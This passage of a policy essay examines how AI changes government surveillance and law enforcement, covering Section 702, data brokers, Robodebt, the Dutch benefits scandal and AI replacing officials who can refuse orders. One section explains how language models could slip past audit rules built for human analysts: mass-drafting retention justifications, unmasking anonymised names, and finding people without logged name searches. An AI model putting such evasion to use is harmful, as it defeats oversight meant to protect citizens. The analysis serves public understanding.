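Some of the suspicion comes from the FBI's record. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* recounts that the surveillance court found "persistent and widespread" violations of the search rules, including searches for people arrested at protests and checks on political donors. According to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, FBI searches for Americans have since fallen from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. In January 2026 testimony, the Brennan Center (2026), a legal advocacy group, objected that the FBI does not track all its searches, so the true figure may be much higher. Even so, a fall this steep suggests that tighter internal rules and public embarrassment can restrain an agency without a warrant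 requirement.

Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering, permits even broader collection overseas. Agencies using it need not name a target, and no court supervises them. Under one programme, the National Security Agency recorded nearly every mobile call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for thirty days.

### What AI adds

Today's AI systems are already good enough to change what a government can do with these records, even if it collects nothing new.

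AI can make it easier for an agency to join records together. A broker's location file identifies phones by number, without names. But the place where a phone spends its nights is usually its owner's home, and a property register or voter roll will often give the name. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013, using the records of 1.5 million phone users, that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of them. Once the agency has a name, it can add licence-plate readings, purchases and social media posts. An investigator could always do this for one phone. The obstacle to doing it for every phone was tedious work, such as reconciling misspelled names, old addresses and incompatible formats. Language models are well suited to that work.

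AI can also read the contents of messages. Older software searched for keywords, so analysts had to guess which words people would use and then read the results. A language model can follow slang and allusions, translate, and summarise thousands of messages between the same people.

Models can also infer personal details that people haven't stated. Robin Staab and colleagues, in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of having people do it. Human readers had supplied the answers used for scoring, so the test favoured traits that a careful person could detect. An agency would gain mainly from the low cost, because it could never have had people read everyone's comments this carefully.

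These abilities weaken rules that agencies wrote with human analysts in mind. Just Security's article gives several examples. Agencies are generally supposed to delete unreviewed messages involving Americans after five years unless a senior official finds a foreign intelligence reason to keep them. A model can draft thousands of such reasons, and an official who has to sign them all is unlikely to read each one. Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must file a request. But a model that reads several reports together may work out who USP1 is without anyone filing a request.

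The rules on searching Americans' messages are perhaps the most vulnerable to AI. They apply when an analyst types in an American's name, phone number or email address, and they create a record that an auditor can check. If the analyst instead asks a model who is organising a protest, it can return a person whose name nobody entered and whose messages never contain the word "protest". The number of FBI searches counted might then stay low or fall while agents learned more about more Americans. A warrant requirement that applied only to searches by name would not cover these queries either.

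How far agencies have gone in this direction is unclear. Any ruling by the surveillance court on AI remains classified.

The models also make mistakes, and when threats are rare, most of the people they flag may be harmless. Suppose 10,000 of 340 million Americans are planning political violence, and a model correctly classifies 99% of both dangerous and harmless people. It would flag 9,900 dangerous people and about 3.4 million harmless ones, so only about one flagged person in 340 would be dangerous. This is a serious problem for an agency trying to stop attacks, but much less of one for a government that wants to frighten its critics. Critics are far more numerous than terrorists and easier to identify, and a few police visits to people flagged by mistake may frighten other critics just as much as accurate ones would.

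### The price of watching one person

Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani tried to measure the fall in the cost of tracking people in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014). They calculated the hourly cost of tracking one person from agents' pay, equipment prices and the fees that phone companies charged the police.

| Method | Approximate cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Covert pursuit by a team of five officers in cars | $275 |
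| Radio beeper that officers follow at a distance | $105 to $113 |
| GPS device on a car, over 28 days | $0.36 |
| Phone location from one mobile company, over 28 days | $0.04 |

GPS was so much cheaper mainly because officers no longer had to be nearby. Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb for judges that a new technique probably violates people's reasonable expectations of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. No court has adopted their rule, but it would let judges replace a vague worry about technology with a cost comparison.

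Their figures cover only tracking someone's location. Someone still had to analyze the results, so a similar calculation for AI should estimate the cost of that analysis. The following assumptions are illustrative.

Suppose an agency already holds a person's messages, emails and transcribed calls, which total 20,000 words a day. Language models process text in tokens, with about four tokens for every three words, so this is about 27,000 tokens. Add 720 location points at 15 tokens each, 720 being the daily average for the Google service at issue in a recent Supreme Court case. Another 500 web visits, payments and other records, at 25 tokens each, bring the total to about 50,000 tokens a day. A language model then writes a 1,000-token summary.

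Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2025, cost $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written at launch. At those prices, reading costs 5 cents per person per day and writing half a cent, or about $20 per person per year in total. The prices are a year old and probably overstate what an agency would now pay for similar work.

A human analyst reading 250 words a minute would need 80 minutes for the messages alone. At $50 an hour, that costs $67 a day, about 1,200 times as much. The drop in cost is therefore much larger than Bankston and Soltani's factor of ten.

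For all 340 million Americans, the model would cost about $6.8 billion a year, compared with a US intelligence budget of more than $100 billion. This leaves out buying and storing the data, paying engineers and checking the results. If those raised the total tenfold, watching the whole country would cost $68 billion a year, which would probably be too expensive. But watching 10,000 journalists, organisers and opposition politicians would still cost only $2 million a year, so the expense that used to protect them has mostly gone.

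### How long courts take to catch up

Many lawyers would say that this underrates the courts. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), Orin Kerr argued that judges try to keep the balance between police and public roughly constant. Courts strengthen Fourth Amendment protection when a new technology makes it much easier for the police to find things out, and loosen it when a technology makes it easier for criminals to hide. If Kerr is right, easier surveillance should lead to stricter rules, and the loss of a practical limit is only temporary.

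His example is wiretapping. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that federal agents who tapped a bootlegger's phone lines had not searched anything, because they never entered his property. The Court abandoned that reasoning in *Katz v. United States* (1967), after FBI agents attached a microphone to the outside of a phone booth. It held that the Fourth Amendment protects people as well as places. *Carpenter* adjusted the balance again by extending that protection to phone location records.

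The latest adjustment came in *Chatrie v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided six to three on 29 June 2026. In 2019, police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to identify phones that had been near the bank. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of data was not a search, and that Okello Chatrie had given up his privacy by turning the service on. The majority rejected both arguments. It reasoned that people do not share private information with a company, in the relevant sense, just by using their phones in ordinary ways.

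*Chatrie* is good evidence for Kerr's theory and seriously weakens the third-party doctrine. Laperruque and Ringrose think it should also end the argument that purchased location data has no constitutional protection, because it makes little sense for a right to disappear when the government pays. But the Court did not rule on purchases. The table below shows roughly how long such corrections take.

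| Practice | Starting point | Court decision against it | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping without a warrant | *Olmstead*, 1928 | *Katz*, 1967 | 39 |
| Warrantless access to data that companies hold | *Smith*, 1979 | *Carpenter*, 2018 (phone location only) | 39 |
| Treating geofence data as outside the amendment | Google's first geofence warrant, 2016 | *Chatrie*, 2026 | 10 |
| Searching Section 702 data for Americans | Section 702, 2008 | *Hasbajrami*, 2025 (one trial court) | 17 |
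| Buying location data | About 2017 | None | At least 9 |

The second gap somewhat overstates the courts' delay, because nobody could track a mobile phone in 1979. The records in *Carpenter* came from 2010 and 2011, so seven or eight years is a better measure. Courts seem to be getting faster, but AI changes so quickly that a decade is still a long delay. During the wiretapping gap, the FBI tapped many people's phones, including Martin Luther King's.

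The geofence case also came too late to change the practice much. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones and said it could no longer answer such warrants. This engineering decision ended the main form of the practice almost a year before the Court ruled. End-to-end encryption also makes surveillance harder without requiring a judge to act, because it prevents a provider from reading its customers' messages. Chatrie himself will not gain much from the ruling either. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that courts will admit the evidence against him because the police relied on a warrant in good faith.

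Purchases are harder to bring before a court because agencies keep them secret, and people cannot challenge surveillance they never learn about.

Most of these rulings concern how the government gets information, but AI mainly changes what the government can do with information it already has. *Hasbajrami* is unusual in treating a later search of that information as a separate intrusion. Kerr himself argued in 2015 that courts should limit how the police use irrelevant files they find on a seized computer, and the same idea would fit here. But this would be new doctrine, which courts have hardly begun to develop.

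Congress has sometimes moved faster than the courts. It gave bank records some protection in 1978, two years after *Miller*, and it ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed the programme. These examples count against the claim that existing law cannot make up for lost practical limits. But the phone programme had run in secret for over a decade, which shows how much such reforms depend on the public finding out.

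### Section 702 in late 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it. Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to temporarily lead the intelligence agencies, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

The surveillance itself continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the old law, any court order already in force remained valid until it expired. The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, so agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, and companies must still cooperate.

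After that date, without new legislation, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. But in June two senior Republican senators asked the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. If a president can authorise surveillance this way, the lapse of a surveillance law may leave the agencies with less supervision than before.

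In November, senior intelligence and justice officials asked Congress to restore the law, arguing that delay endangers lives. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Some members of both parties want to add the renewal to the annual defence bill before January, when a new Congress takes office with Democrats in control of both chambers. More than 25 civil society groups oppose this and want a warrant requirement. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and the law remained lapsed in early December.

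The main reform proposal is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which members of both parties introduced in both chambers on 12 March. It would renew Section 702 while closing the gaps that allow backdoor searches and data-broker purchases without a warrant. Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In April 2024, the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement for backdoor searches on a tied vote of 212 to 212. Days later it passed a separate bill against data-broker purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

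Just Security's article supports the reform bill but recommends that Congress separately require agencies to show that the rules on deletion, masking and searching still work when a language model does the reading. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for new civil liberties laws.

### European human rights law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects "private and family life", home and correspondence. It has no equivalent of the third-party doctrine. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), where the facts were almost the same as in *Smith v. Maryland*. A phone company had given the police a list of dialled numbers. A European government can still obtain such records, but it needs a clear legal basis and must show that the intrusion is necessary and proportionate.

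The European court also makes it easier to challenge secret programmes than the US Supreme Court does. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. The European court often lets people challenge a surveillance law itself if it might apply to them and they have no effective remedy in their own country.

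The European Court of Human Rights has looser standards in other ways. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have safeguards at every stage. Britain's system failed partly because no independent body authorised the interception and because analysts needed no prior internal approval to use search terms linked to a particular person. Internal approval is a much weaker check than the judge's warrant that American reformers want. The judgment came eight years after Snowden's disclosures, when Parliament had already replaced the law.

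*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) applied Article 8 to facial recognition. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on social media and stopped him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin could not prove they had used it. The judges at the European Court of Human Rights inferred it from how quickly the police found him and from the government's failure to deny it. They found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. They thought using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law.

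European law is therefore harder to work around than American law, and it deals better with secrecy. But the judgment changed nothing in Moscow, where the metro's cameras kept running. Hungary is a harder test because it is a member state that still accepts the court's authority. In March 2025, its parliament banned events such as the Budapest Pride march and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. The march took place that June.

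### Political effects

The best evidence that AI surveillance suppresses protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with data on government purchases of facial recognition. They found these purchases among nearly three million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought significantly more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

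Testing whether the cameras worked was harder. Governments buy them where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make them look useless or even harmful. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which local officials do not control. Weather that favored protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere. Companies that won the contracts also later developed more software, for commercial customers as well as the government, so repression and innovation reinforced each other.

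The study's design is clever, but its results are not conclusive. Facial recognition purchases were not random, and the places that bought it may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. The unrest data come from news reports, so a place that became better at suppressing news could look calmer than it was. The study also covers a state where police could already detain protesters more or less at will.

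*The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) argues that the same technology could push democracies in an authoritarian direction. Part of the argument is about replacing human police, and part is about surveillance alone. Pervasive monitoring makes opponents easier to find and large movements harder to organise, and it is cheap enough for a city or a county sheriff. Tokson calls the process "authoritarian drift" because it needs no coup, and wants judges to supervise AI camera networks before they become entrenched. The mechanism is plausible, and it fits the laboratory finding that people resist more when they can communicate privately. But surveillance may help an existing authoritarian government much more than it helps to create one. The examples of political control come mostly from countries that were already authoritarian, and Britain's governments still lose elections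 even though the country has had dense camera networks for decades and its police scan large numbers of faces.

Surveillance could also work by making people censor themselves, which researchers call a chilling effect. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that readership of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism dropped by a fifth or more after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, and then kept falling. In an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), some participants read a reminder that the government might be monitoring them online. Those who thought the monitoring was justified became less willing to express an opinion they believed to be unpopular.

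These results show that awareness of surveillance can change behaviour, at least a little, but they do not show much about politics. Interest in terrorism may have been falling in 2013 for other reasons, and reading an encyclopedia is very different from joining a party. Stoycheff measured only what people said they would do. The wider literature also has a sampling problem, since people who have stopped speaking out are hard to find and may not admit why. And a chilling effect requires people to know or suspect that someone is watching, so secret surveillance can help a government find its opponents without deterring anyone.

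People can also suddenly lose their fear of cameras. More than 100,000 people joined the banned march in Budapest, by most estimates, and the police later said they would not fine the participants. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities, under probably the densest surveillance in the world, held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the government's COVID restrictions. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. But the police used phone records to trace people who had been near the protests, and over the following weeks, when there was no longer a crowd to object, they quietly questioned or detained participants one at a time.

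## Automated enforcement of the law

Once a government knows about a breach of the law, somebody still has to open a file, decide whether the case is worth pursuing, write to the person and deal with the reply. Under perfect enforcement, the government would pursue nearly every breach, so officials would no longer have to choose cases.

### Why most breaches go unpunished

Legislatures pass more rules than anyone can enforce. Rozenshtein counts thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations in the United States, so prosecutors have to choose which cases to bring and police have to use their judgement. He regards this discretion as a protection against tyranny because it leaves room for mercy. For example, an officer can let off a driver who was speeding to a hospital.

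Legislatures also set penalties on the assumption that most offenders will not be caught. The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that deterrence depends on both the size of a penalty and the chance of having to pay it, so a state can save money on police by raising fines. Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and police catch 2% of offences. Each offence then costs a driver $4 on average, and someone who speeds to work 250 days a year pays about $1,000. If cameras catch 95% of offences and the driver keeps speeding as often, the same driver would pay about $47,500 a year. To keep the average cost at $4 per offence, the legislature would have to cut the fine to about $4.20.

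Most drivers would slow down if speed limits were perfectly enforced. New York City has reported that speeding fell by more than 70% where it installed cameras. Perfect enforcement might therefore reduce punishment overall, and many people would call that a success for speeding or tax fraud.

Perfect enforcement is more worrying when the law itself is bad. Kolt fears that it would end civil disobedience and obstruct legal reform, because people who wanted to challenge a law might face sanctions before a court heard them. Gay sex was a crime in Texas until the US Supreme Court struck down the state's law in 2003. If the police had detected every breach, few gay Texans could have lived openly enough to campaign against the law. Ulysses Grant, by contrast, said in his 1869 inaugural address that strict enforcement was the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. But this works only if the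 law catches people with some influence.

### Whether American law permits total enforcement

The US constitution says the president must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Courts have not read this as a duty to pursue every offender. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, partly because agencies must decide how to use limited resources.

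Rozenshtein asks what happens to this reasoning when resources are no longer limited. He imagines a president who orders a single AI system to identify every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and start proceedings against each one. The president could defend this as merely thorough or, more boldly, argue that the Constitution requires it, since Congress wrote the law and a shortage of staff no longer excuses leniency.

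The modest version of this argument is convincing, because American law contains no general right to benefit from lax enforcement. The bolder version is weaker, because *Heckler* also gave reasons for discretion that would apply even if an agency had unlimited staff, such as whether a case fits the agency's overall policy. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to let Texas and Louisiana challenge the Biden administration's decision to focus immigration arrests on certain groups. A president could probably still choose to enforce the law leniently.

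Procedure is a bigger obstacle to total enforcement. Criminal defendants have a right to a lawyer and usually to a jury, and detecting more crimes does not provide more judges to try them. In 2024 the Supreme Court extended the right to a jury to people the Securities and Exchange Commission wants to fine for fraud. Total enforcement is therefore easiest where an agency can act first and leave the person to object afterward, for example by stopping a benefit or withholding a tax refund. Chinese courts keep a list of people who have failed to obey judgments, and booking systems automatically refuse to sell them plane and high-speed rail tickets. The list is the best-known part of China's "social credit" system, which is much less unified than Rozenshtein's account suggests.

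### Punishing only opponents

A government that can detect every breach of the law could keep a record of everybody's offences and use it only against its critics. Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, warned of a similar danger in a 1940 speech. With so many crimes on the books, he said, a prosecutor can choose a person he dislikes and then look for an offence to charge. That search took investigators a long time in 1940, but an AI system that had already compared everyone's records with every statute could identify an offence at once.

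American law offers such defendants little protection. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), hundreds of thousands of young men had failed to register for a possible military draft. The government prosecuted only a few, all of whom had announced their refusal or been reported by others. The Supreme Court upheld the policy because David Wayte had not shown that the government chose to prosecute him because of his protest. Since *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who wants to see the prosecution's files to support a claim of selective prosecution must first produce some evidence that the government did not prosecute similar people.

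Staffing still limits this kind of enforcement. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to deport foreign students and academics who had taken part in pro-Palestinian protests. An official testified that analysts, some of them moved from other work, had gone through more than 5,000 names, mostly from a website that profiles activists, and written reports on more than 100 people. A language model could have drafted a report on every name. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the deportation policy violated the First Amendment.

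Selective punishment threatens the rule of law more than total enforcement does. Total enforcement may be cruel, but it satisfies most of Fuller's principles. It satisfies congruence better than present practice does, because officials would apply the rules as published. It would also catch donors, judges and ministers' children, so the ruler would face the broad resistance that Weingast's model predicts. A ruler who punishes only critics avoids that resistance, and each prosecution looks valid on its own.

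Total and selective enforcement may differ little in practice, since a state with perfect detection needs only a list of exemptions to turn the first into the second. But a complete record of breaches would show whom the government had let off, evidence that defendants like Wayte have lacked. Defendants would still need a court to order its release.

### Appeals that come too late

Automated enforcement can also fail people who have done nothing wrong, even if everyone involved means well. Suppose a state checks 10 million people for breaches of a rule that 0.5% of them have broken. If its system catches 95% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 47,500 people who broke the rule and 99,500 who did not.

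| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In breach | 47,500 | 2,500 |
| Not in breach | 99,500 | 9,850,500 |

More than two thirds of the flags are wrong. If a tribunal can hear 5,000 appeals a month, hearing everyone who was wrongly flagged takes about 20 months. If the people who were correctly flagged appeal too, it takes 29 months. If the state repeats the check every year with the same results, the tribunal receives 99,500 well-founded appeals a year but can hear only 60,000, so its backlog keeps growing.

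A slow appeal does the most harm when the state collects the money before the appeal is decided, because a right to appeal is not much use to someone who cannot pay the rent this month.

A short queue can be misleading too, because many people never appeal. If only 5% of those wrongly flagged appealed, the tribunal would finish within a month, and about 94,500 people would be left with penalties they did not deserve. AI could help by drafting appeals or picking out obvious mistakes, but making the original system more accurate would help more. With a false-flag rate of 0.1%, 9,950 people would be wrongly flagged, and the tribunal could hear them all in two months.

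### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made mistakes on a large scale. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The scheme used tax records to find a person's income over a longer period, often a year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. If the result was higher than the person had reported, the government assumed it had overpaid them unless they could prove otherwise.

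A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, go on benefits and truthfully report no income. Averaging the income over the year gives A$500 a fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden income in 13 fortnights and is left with a debt.

Officials had used income averaging before, but sparingly. According to the royal commission into the scheme (overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023), they used to review about 20,000 files a year by hand and asked employers for details if they could not resolve a discrepancy with the recipient. From September 2016, the Department of Human Services sent 20,000 notices a week. It left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. It demanded evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, though its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Pilots had already shown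 that only about 40% of people made contact.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, which approved a later settlement, Beach (2026) noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

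Almost every check inside the government failed. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, the welfare policy department, warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that how officials assessed income would not change. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked whether the scheme was legal, and officials misled him. He reported that the debts were accurate given the available information, and ministers then cited his report in response to critics. An anti-corruption watchdog later found that a deputy secretary had corruptly misled the Ombudsman, but Canberra Daily reports that the watchdog did not refer her for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible.

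Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled repeatedly that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but their rulings made little difference. The department followed their directions in each case but ignored the reasoning and went on averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, so no higher ruling settled the question, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level.

AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) pointed out that Australia's High Court had quickly struck down a comparable illegality in 1977, before most of these oversight bodies existed.

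Litigation finally stopped the scheme. Two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. But the Solicitor-General then advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government conceded Amato's case. The law firm Gordon Legal then took on a class action without any guarantee of payment, and the judge doubted that anyone could have brought it otherwise.

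After a change of government, the royal commission uncovered documents that led to a second settlement, with A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme started. The scheme was part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

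### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and corrects the amount later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring files by hand, but nobody told them why the model had selected a file. Investigators also used cruder methods, such as stopping payments to all the customers of a childminding agency they suspected.

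The penalties did the most damage. The authority interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had failed to pay or document a small part of the required contribution had to return the whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused an ordinary repayment plan to parents they decided had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

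Unlike the Australian tribunal, the Dutch courts accepted their government's reasoning. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parliament had demanded tougher action after a fraud scandal in 2013. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families, but little changed. That same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors ignored her.

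Pressure from outside the administration eventually worked. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, kept pursuing their cases, and two journalists and two members of parliament forced the release of documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed the courts and parliament as well as ministers. The government resigned in January 2021. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and formed another government.

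Neither scheme needed advanced AI. Robodebt's central calculation was division, and the Dutch model did a kind of risk scoring that insurers had used for years. Better technology might have prevented some of Robodebt's mistakes, since a language model can read payslips and bank statements, but it would also have removed a practical limit on the scheme. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries, which was one reason the scheme didn't produce the expected savings. With a competent chatbot, the government could have continued the scheme at lower cost.

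### Cancelling grants with ChatGPT

In 2025, President Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used a modern language model to look for grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. According to evidence from lawsuits over the cuts, two DOGE employees gave ChatGPT short summaries of grants and asked for a yes or no, with a very brief reason, on whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. One of the grants it flagged was for replacing a museum's heating and ventilation system. The endowment cancelled more than 1,400 grants that April. In July, a federal judge found that the cancellations had probably violated the First Amendment by penalising writers for their viewpoints.

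The grant recipients had not broken any law, so this was not strictly law enforcement. But two people with a chatbot could sort the work of thousands of scholars by political theme. The model's mistakes did not matter much to those two, because an official who wants to cut grants anyway has little reason to check for false positives.

### Algorithmic rule by law

Smuha (2026) argues in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law* that rule by law can arise through carelessness, when officials apply rules rigidly and forget their purpose, or deliberately, when a government uses legal forms to weaken the checks on it. Algorithmic rule by law is rule by law carried out through automated systems, which spread it quickly and make it hard to see. Smuha treats the Dutch scandal as a careless case, in which algorithms amplified a policy that was already too rigid, and DOGE's grant cancellations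 as a deliberate one.

Her main argument is that translating law into code gives a few programmers, who may work for a contractor, much of the discretion that trained civil servants used to have. Officials interpret a statute's open terms when they meet a particular case, but programmers have to settle the meaning in advance, for everyone. Agencies may also come to care more about efficiency than fairness, and courts and legislatures find it harder to supervise a system they cannot understand.

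The theory fits the Dutch case very well but Robodebt less so. The law specified "actual" fortnightly income and Robodebt used something else, so the scheme did not apply the law too literally. The discrepancy does illustrate the problem of translation, but the department's lawyers had noticed it before the scheme began. The larger failure was that people who knew about it went ahead.

Smuha focuses on the European Union and finds its legal protections inadequate too. EU data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A government can try to avoid this restriction by having an official look at each file, as the Dutch tax authority did. In 2023 the EU's highest court made this harder by ruling that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

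Defenders of automation reply that human discretion is often arbitrary. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Thoughtful attention to individual cases seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. Rozenshtein accepts that automated enforcement, by treating identical violations identically, might satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection better than human officials do. Papadaki notes in *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law?* (2025) that some scholars expect well-designed machine learning to be less biased than people.

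This reply is probably right for simple rules with reliable data. But a system can treat people alike only according to the facts it records. Robodebt consistently treated someone who had worked for six months like someone who had worked all year on half the pay. A mistake in a national system also harms everyone in the same position, whereas a biased judge harms only the people who come before that judge.

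Such a mistake is also easier to correct, if someone can bring it before a court. The ruling in Amato's case undermined every debt that rested on averaging alone, whereas asylum seekers have to challenge an erratic judge one decision at a time. To bring such a case, people need to know what the rule is, and Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. Disclosing them once would not be enough because, as Smuha points out, whoever runs a system can change its settings almost instantly without anyone noticing.

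## Replacing officials and soldiers who can refuse orders

Robodebt lasted as long as it did partly because officials who doubted its legality kept running it. Elsewhere, officials and soldiers have refused orders, sometimes forcing leaders to back down. If AI systems take over those jobs, whether anyone can still refuse will depend on how developers built the systems.

Subordinates who object to an order can refuse it openly, but many stall, resign or talk to the press instead. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that AI systems would lack officials' reasons for resisting, such as job protection, fear of prosecution and personal conviction, unless somebody designed an equivalent. They also would not leak, because agencies would build them to keep secrets. In January 2004 a military policeman, Joseph Darby, gave army investigators photographs of guards abusing prisoners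 at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, abuse that might otherwise have stayed hidden for much longer.

Human refusal is not a very reliable check, though. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion offered to excuse men who did not feel up to shooting the Jews of Józefów, in Poland. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at first. Officials also resist good orders. For more than a decade after the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, southern school boards and governors obstructed the ruling with many of the methods that other officials have used to resist abuses.

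### Washington in 1973 and Seoul in 2024

In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, who had subpoenaed recordings of Nixon's conversations. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence, so he resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Solicitor General Robert Bork, the third in line, then received the order and dismissed Cox that evening. The episode became known as the Saturday Night Massacre.

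The refusals did not save Cox, because Nixon needed only one willing official and could keep asking until he found one. But they showed the public that something was badly wrong. Protest telegrams flooded Washington, and members of Congress introduced impeachment resolutions. Within three days Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes Cox had sought, and he soon had to accept a new special prosecutor. The following July the Supreme Court ordered him to surrender more recordings. He resigned in August 1974, after leading Republicans told him that he had lost the Senate's support. Most of the pressure that forced him out came from Congress, the courts, the press and his own party. The two resignations helped mainly by giving them all the same signal at the same moment, which is a condition for resistance in Weingast's model.

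Refusal mattered more directly in South Korea. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the army banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so the outcome depended on whether at least 151 of the 300 members could enter the building and vote before soldiers stopped them.

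An operations officer at the command that controls the airspace over central Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because he did not know why they were flying. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that he received an order from his commander to bring the legislators out, and that he told a follow-up unit not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Many of the soldiers who reached the Assembly moved slowly and avoided using force. Few people refused outright, and some obeyed and broke windows to get in.

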